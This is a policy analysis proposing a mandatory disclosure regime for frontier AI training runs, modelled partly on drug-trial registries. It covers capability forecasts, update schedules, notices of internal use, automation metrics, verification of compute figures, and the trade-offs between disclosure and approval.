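Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, lists facts a company could report before training begins, including the expected start and end dates, the number of operations, a description of the training data, and the location, owner and power source of the computing cluster. The end date would be especially useful to testers, who could hire staff and build hard tasks while the model was still training.

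Mulani and Whittlestone, in *Proposing a Foundation Model Information-Sharing Regime for the UK*, designed a voluntary scheme in which companies would send "training run reports" to a small government team, if possible at least a month before training. A warning rule could combine this with the EU's deadline, so that a report would be due within two weeks of the decision to train and at least a month before training starts.

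*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) offers a much fuller design for a national registry. Entries would cover a model's size, training computation, data, architecture, security and test results. But developers would have to register a model only before deploying it publicly, when their staff might already have been using it for months, and a model they never released would not appear.

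The American drug registry also accepts entries up to three weeks after a trial has begun, a delay that matters little when the trial lasts for years. An AI company given the same three weeks could finish a large run before reporting it.

The rule also needs a trigger. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), a blueprint for federal law from a Washington policy group, would cover a developer that has begun a training run of at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and has spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A company that kept every run below 10<sup>26</sup> would not be covered, however much it spent. Covering developers that meet either condition would close that gap. The group does propose that the regulator review the compute threshold on a fixed schedule and eventually define frontier models by what they can do.

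### A forecast filed before the tests

Belfield also suggests that companies report the capability level they expect and whether the model will approach any of their risk thresholds. Like the registered primary outcome of a drug trial, this forecast would keep a company from claiming afterward that it had expected whatever result it got.

A useful forecast would have to name the test, the tools and computing time the model will get, and a range for the result. For example, a company might file a forecast giving an 80% chance that its next model's time horizon will be between 40 and 90 hours. If the model reached 200 hours, anyone with access to the filing could see that the result had surprised the company too.

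Officials could also score these forecasts. Suppose that a company gives a probability *p* that its model will cross a danger threshold, and *x* is 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. The penalty is (*p* − *x*)<sup>2</sup>. If the company privately believes that the chance is *q*, it expects this penalty:

expected penalty = *q*(1 − *p*)<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *q*)*p*<sup>2</sup>

This is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so a company does best by filing the probability it believes. A company that believed the chance was 30% would expect a penalty of 0.21 if it filed 30%, and 0.27 if it filed a reassuring 5%. The score would matter only if it had consequences, such as closer examination of companies with bad records.

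Belfield points out that officials could compare the forecast with the planned computation, the length of the run and the amount of data. Scaling laws connect these figures, so a company that reported a huge run but forecast a tiny gain would need to explain the mismatch. The comparison is less precise now that so much capability comes from reinforcement learning and better methods.

### Updates at fixed stages

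A drug company can leave an outdated completion date in the American registry for most of a year. The same delay would be far more harmful for AI. The table is based on the assumption that time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months.

| Update rule | Longest wait | Growth in the best time horizon during the wait |
|---|---|---|
| Once a year, as for a drug trial's expected completion date | 12 months | 10-fold |
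| Twice a year, as McKernon and colleagues propose | 6 months | 3.2-fold |
| Quarterly | 3 months | 1.8-fold |
| Within four business days of an important change | About 6 days | 4% |

Americans for Responsible Innovation would combine the last two. It borrows them from American securities law, which requires listed companies to file quarterly reports and disclose major events within days. But the four-day rule it proposes applies only to changes in how far AI has automated research. A rule for capability jumps would also need reports when pretraining ends, when a large new stage of reinforcement learning begins, when a score falls outside the forecast range, when staff start using the model, and when the company stops the run.

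The torcetrapib trial shows why significant results should trigger disclosure, even between scheduled reports, because its decisive result came about three years ahead of schedule. A developer should likewise have to report a training snapshot that is far better at hacking than anyone forecast. The independent tests that California recommended in November could provide the scores needed to identify such a jump.

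### Results for models that never come out

Missing drug results made approved drugs look better than they were, but missing AI results could mislead in either direction. If companies hide failed runs, outsiders will overestimate how much capability a large run usually adds. Outsiders will also underestimate what the most capable models can do if companies hide the ones that are too strong to release.

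The rule would require a closing report whenever a company abandoned a model or decided to keep it for internal use. The company would have a short period, perhaps 30 days, to file the test results and the reason for its decision. Mulani and Whittlestone come closest to proposing this. Their reports begin before training, so a run that never led to a release would still leave a record, and they ask for a full account of the tests and their results. American drug companies can delay reporting trial results by certifying that they are still developing the drug. An AI rule should not allow this, because nearly every developer could say the same about its model.

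Mulani and Whittlestone also warn that a company asked for results might stop running tests that could reveal a risk. They suggest assurances about how officials will use the information, and possibly some protection from liability. Kolt and Brass, in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, also favour legal safe harbours for companies that report. Americans for Responsible Innovation would protect a company from penalties for a truthful disclosure alone, but not from ordinary lawsuits over harm. That seems the better balance, since reporting a danger first should not let a company escape a claim for damage. The surest remedy is to specify the tests in advance, so that a company breaks the rule if it fails to report a result.

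### Notice of internal use

A company should have to file a separate notice before it widens internal use of a model. The notice would give the planned date, the number of staff with access, and whether the model could reach the internet or the company's own code. This would avoid the gap that the phase 1 exemption leaves in American drug registration.

Americans for Responsible Innovation defines deployment to include internal use, so its safety standards and examinations would apply to a model that the company never sold. IFP, the think tank Institute for Progress, wants companies to publish the gap between their internal and public models on every measure. If both models have a time horizon, outsiders could convert the gap into time:

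internal lead = 3.6 months × log<sub>2</sub>(internal horizon / public horizon)

A company whose staff used a model with an 81-hour horizon while the public had one with 27 hours would be about 5.7 months ahead of its customers. A sudden increase in that lead would be a warning even if the company gave no details of the model.

No reporting schedule can give fast enough notice of some abilities. Peter Wildeford, a co-founder of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, argues in Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* that the public deserves disclosure "closer in time to when the capabilities are noticed". But if a model can, for example, explain a new route to a biological weapon, publishing that immediately might help people who want to build one, so the developer should tell officials and biosecurity specialists first.

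### How far AI speeds up research

A register of training runs would have missed most of Anthropic's recent acceleration. Drug forecasters went wrong in a similar way when they relied on outdated success rates. An AI disclosure rule therefore needs regular figures on the pace of research itself.

Americans for Responsible Innovation would require companies to disclose the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each category of research, and the share of AI output that a person checks. Companies' own estimates, such as the number of researcher hours that AI replaces, could only supplement these figures. In each filing, companies would also have to apply a set test of meaningful oversight, with criteria such as whether supervisors get too much AI output too quickly to assess it. DiMolfetta reported in October that the group was offering a framework on this subject as a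 White House task force shaped the government's dealings with developers (*Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, 2026).

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, 2026) proposes metrics for the extent and effects of automation, including gains in computing efficiency, staff opinions, and how long people take to find defects of different severity. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) objects that such measures lag behind events and that nobody has said what value would be too high. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish some figures of this kind, but neither has named a level that would trigger limits.

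This is a serious problem for a rule that would stop research at a certain point, but a warning rule can work without a set limit. If the share of computing power used for autonomous research rose from 20% to 50% in one quarter, officials would have good reason to ask questions, even if nobody could say whether 50% was dangerous.

IFP asks for similar information, including how much of a company's progress comes from pretraining, reinforcement learning, data and better algorithms. But it doesn't recommend legally requiring companies to disclose these figures. It would limit mandates to risk management, incidents, whistleblower protection and the documents that describe how a company wants its models to behave. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report on a workshop held by the Georgetown University research centre, notes that companies already share some information informally with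 American agencies and warns that strict legal duties could lead them to let their lawyers decide what officials hear.

According to the same report, voluntary disclosure has produced patchy information, companies often have little reason to collect it, and some may choose what to release to attract investment. Requiring a short list of figures and discussing everything else informally would lose less information than relying on voluntary disclosure. The list would need regular revision because the measures that matter will change.

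*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes using securities law itself. Companies would have to tell investors about AI incidents and risks that are material to the business, and large private firms would lose their exemption from public reporting. Anthropic's listing prospectus shows that this can work, because the company used it to announce that it had met its threshold for accelerated research. But investors care about what affects the value of their shares, and a new ability to break into hospitals' software might not affect that value until somebody used it.

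### Who should see what

Belfield would have companies publish some facts and send others only to trusted bodies such as their own governments. For example, a company could publicly confirm that its security was adequate but describe the protections only to officials. CSET's workshop considered the same two levels of disclosure. Americans for Responsible Innovation would keep the research filings confidential but release public summaries on safety, evaluation and oversight, along with a yearly report combining the companies' figures. IFP generally prefers publication.

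A workable division might look like this:

| Information | Public | Officials and approved testers |
|---|---|---|
| Planned run | Company, starting quarter and rough size | Exact dates, operations, data and cluster |
| Capability forecast | Whether the company expects to cross a danger threshold | Full forecast, with ranges |
| Internal use | Start date and a summary of the tests | Scores, safeguards and staff access |
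| Pace of research | Summary of human oversight | Computing shares, efficiency gains and review rates |
| Security | Whether it meets the required standard | The protections in detail |

The full forecast could become public after the model's release, or after a year if the company never released it. American law already has a similar rule for trials of unapproved medical devices, whose registry entries stay private until NIH publishes them.

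Belfield argues that schools, universities, job centres and retraining providers could prepare for a strong model if they knew when it was coming, and the public column would let them see this. Outsiders also need a public list to spot missing entries, as the Bennett Institute does with overdue drug trials. If the AI register were wholly confidential, only officials could do this.

Kolt and Brass suggest removing the developer's name from reports that could damage its reputation. There are so few frontier companies that readers could often guess the name, so anonymity would work better for minor incidents than for the description of a record-breaking model.

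### Checking the filings

A filing is of little use if the company can make up the figures in it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, finds that the American, British and European approaches all relied on companies' own computing figures and had no independent technical way to check them. He rates twenty possible mechanisms by how soon anyone could use them.

Cloud providers' records are ready now. Providers already record which chips a customer rents and for how long, how the chips are connected and how much power they draw. Suppose a developer rents 20,000 chips for 90 days, and each can carry out at most 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. The bill sets an upper limit:

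20,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × (90 × 86,400) ≈ 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations

At 40% of full speed, the run would use about 6 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. At 65%, it would pass 10<sup>26</sup>, and the bill alone could not show which speed the engineers had reached. The records can therefore expose a hidden run or a wildly false figure, but they can't show whether a run near the threshold crossed it. They are also incomplete, because a developer can split a run between providers or use its own data centre.

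Software can help to spot unreported runs. In one set of tests that Ansari describes, programs identified AI training from power and network use with 95% accuracy. But training runs are a small share of the work data centres do. If 10 of 1,000 large jobs were training runs, and the software was right 95% of the time about each kind of job, it would flag about 59 jobs, and only 9 or 10 of those would be training runs. Nobody has properly tested the software against a developer who tries to disguise the work. Chips that count their own operations in a tamper-proof way would be better, but they would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common, so a warning rule would have to work without them until then.

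Auditors can check things that no meter records, such as whether a company ran the tests it promised. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes that government staff do this first, under a system modelled on the Federal Reserve's permanent supervision of the largest banks. Private auditors could join later. Developers would pay them through a fund run by the regulator, no auditor could depend too heavily on one client, and the government would assign some of them. These safeguards address much of the criticism of Anthropic's draft bill, which would let companies choose and pay their own evaluators. The audits would also need officials with rare skills, and IFP thinks the American government's testing centre would need at least $84 million a year.

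Employees may be the best check on unreported training runs. CSET notes that most whistleblower protections cover reports of illegal conduct, so staff who see something alarming but lawful have little protection. Mandatory disclosure would partly solve this by making it illegal to hide a run or falsify a forecast. Staff could then agree that their company had failed to report a model, even if they disagreed about whether the model was dangerous.

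The penalty should also require little effort from the regulator. Powers that take more effort to enforce can go largely unused, as the FDA's have. McKernon and colleagues propose fines based on turnover, but would rely mainly on requiring customers to check that a model is registered before they use it. This resembles the journal editors' rule, but it would do nothing about a model with no customers. Cloud providers could help cover that case by asking for a registration number before renting out a very large cluster.

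Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) proposes making federal contracts conditional on tests before deployment, which would give the government leverage over any company that sells to it. Kolt and Brass suggest that companies joining a voluntary scheme pay a deposit that is returned gradually as they report in good faith. The regulator would already hold the money, which avoids the usual difficulty of collecting fines.

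### Secrets, rivals and races

Companies will object that dates and computing figures reveal their costs and release plans. Belfield accepts that this information is commercially sensitive and that officials must weigh this against the public benefit. Giving the quarter a training run starts and its rough size would reveal much less than an exact date. IFP adds that most leading companies in America and China probably know the general technical facts already, though IFP would withhold details of new breakthroughs.

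Figures on algorithmic efficiency are harder to share. A competitor that learned which method had doubled a rival's progress could save months of work, and Anthropic redacted such evidence from METR's report for roughly this reason. These details should go only to officials, and even then they could leak. Mulani and Whittlestone propose a team of one policy manager and two experts, with strict limits on who may read the full reports. A team that small is easier to protect than a large agency, but foreign spies would still want a single file of every company's plans. The rule should therefore require companies to report the size of an efficiency gain, but not the method behind it.

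The burden on small firms is a weaker objection. A company that can pay for a frontier run has already written down when, where and how it will train. Belfield notes that the paperwork would cost a small fraction of the run. Smaller companies have a better complaint about secrecy, because they can't prepare to meet a standard they haven't seen. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (2026) describes federal rules that the government had not published.

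No national rule can force a foreign company to report a run that has no connection with the country. CSET and IFP suggest that American intelligence agencies should collect more information on foreign developers. McKernon and colleagues want national registries to use compatible forms, so that one government could accept another's entry. China has had a registry for some algorithms since 2021, but developers file within ten days after publication, and its main purpose is to manage effects on public opinion.

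The developer of an open-weight model can report its training run, but anyone can then download the model and add abilities without telling anybody. This has mattered less for capability jumps at the frontier, because open models have usually followed closely behind closed ones. CSET warns that the gap could grow if companies automate their research in private. Surprises would then be more likely to come from closed models, which a registry can cover.

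The most worrying objection is that disclosure could speed up a race. McKernon and colleagues list this among the risks of a registry, and Belfield expects that a company might change its plans to beat a rival's published date. The number of similar cancer drugs suggests that companies react to each other's projects. Publishing the information late or only approximately would reduce this effect but not eliminate it.

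Secrecy can speed up a race too, because a company that can't see its rivals may assume the worst. In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies asked the American government to help build the means to control the pace of automated AI development. IFP points out that companies or countries that agreed to control the pace would need some way to trust that others were keeping to the agreement. Disclosure could make a race better or worse, probably depending on whether such an agreement exists. That is another reason to give officials the exact dates and the public only the quarter.

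### A dozen related runs

Even perfect filings would not let forecasters predict AI results the way they predict drug approvals. Out of every hundred drugs, a fairly steady number are approved, but frontier companies might start only a dozen important training runs in a year. Those runs also have much in common, because the companies use similar chips and methods, hire each other's staff and read the same papers. When reinforcement learning produced the first reasoning models, several companies' results improved within months.

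Suppose that each of twelve runs has a 15% chance of producing a capability jump. In one case, the runs are independent. In the other, there is a 20% chance that a powerful new method appears. Each run's chance of a jump is 55% if the method appears and 5% if it doesn't, which still averages to 15%.

| | Independent runs | Runs that share methods |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of jumps | 1.8 | 1.8 |
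| Chance of no jumps | 14% | 43% |
| Chance of five or more | 2% | 18% |

A forecaster who reported only the expected number would give the same answer in both cases. But a government should prepare differently for the second case, because most years would be quiet and a few overwhelming.

Nobody knows whether the 15% is right either. Even if the runs were independent, the true chance of a jump in each could still be as high as 22% after a year with twelve runs and no jumps. Drug researchers can estimate success rates from thousands of finished projects. At twelve runs a year, AI forecasters would need centuries to collect that many filings, and the methods would have changed many times by then.

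Developers' own forecasts would also be slow to check. Suppose a company claims each result has only a 10% chance of exceeding its forecast range, when the true chance is 30%. Over ten independent forecasts, there would be a 62% chance that three or more results exceed their ranges, compared with 7% if the company's claim were accurate. Officials would often catch the overconfidence, but ten runs could take one company years. They could ask for forecasts on many tests in each run, but a new method might raise all the scores together, so those forecasts might not be independent.

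The filings would therefore be most useful as news about particular models. If a company reports that it has planned a run twenty times its usual size, expects the model to cross a hacking threshold in May and will let staff use it in June, an official can start preparing without a base rate.

### Disclosure or approval

Under a disclosure rule, the developer still decides whether to train, use or release a model, while a system like the FDA's would require the developer to get permission. Approval did more than registration to make drug development predictable.

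McKernon and colleagues argue against combining an early registry with licensing. They reason that licences work in mature fields, where regulators know which tests matter, and that AI safety tests were not at that stage in 2024. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar dilemma, in which acting too soon can fix bad rules in place but waiting can leave people exposed. It supports California's approach of letting companies design their own precautions while the state checks their claims, and calls for stronger testing and better reporting of serious incidents.

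Supporters of binding rules reply that a warning doesn't stop anything. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups, including Consumer Reports and the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders that transparency "will continue to fall short" without binding federal standards and compulsory independent audits. They are right that a company could meet every disclosure requirement and still release a dangerous model.

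Requiring approval before release has a drawback when models improve this fast. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months. If reviewing a model took that long, the best time horizon would grow almost sevenfold in the meantime at the current pace, and the company would be using newer models internally while the public waited. A slow review could therefore widen the gap between internal and public models, which is what makes internal models so hard to see. If officials are to hold a model back, they should do it before staff use it widely.

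They would also have to publish their criteria. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's August blueprint, the Trump administration was regularly blocking frontier model releases on unspecified grounds. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, quoted by Fortune, called the emerging system a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime". Secret approval can delay a model, but it provides poor warning because outsiders learn neither the test nor the result, and can't build a record to forecast from.

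American drug law has a middle course that suits AI better. Before testing a new drug in people, a company sends its plans to the FDA and can normally begin 30 days later unless the agency objects. An AI developer would similarly file its test results and safeguards before wide internal use, then wait a fixed period. At the current pace, the best time horizon grows by about 21% in a month and 9% in two weeks, so even cautious officials would have reason to keep the wait short. The developer could proceed if the agency didn't respond in time, so an understaffed agency wouldn't block everything by accident.

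Officials would need a legal power to object, and a limit on that power. Americans for Responsible Innovation proposes emergency orders that take effect at once and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asks a court to extend them. The court would require substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. Such evidence is hard to gather from nothing in three days, but much easier if officials already have the company's forecast, test scores and plans for internal use.
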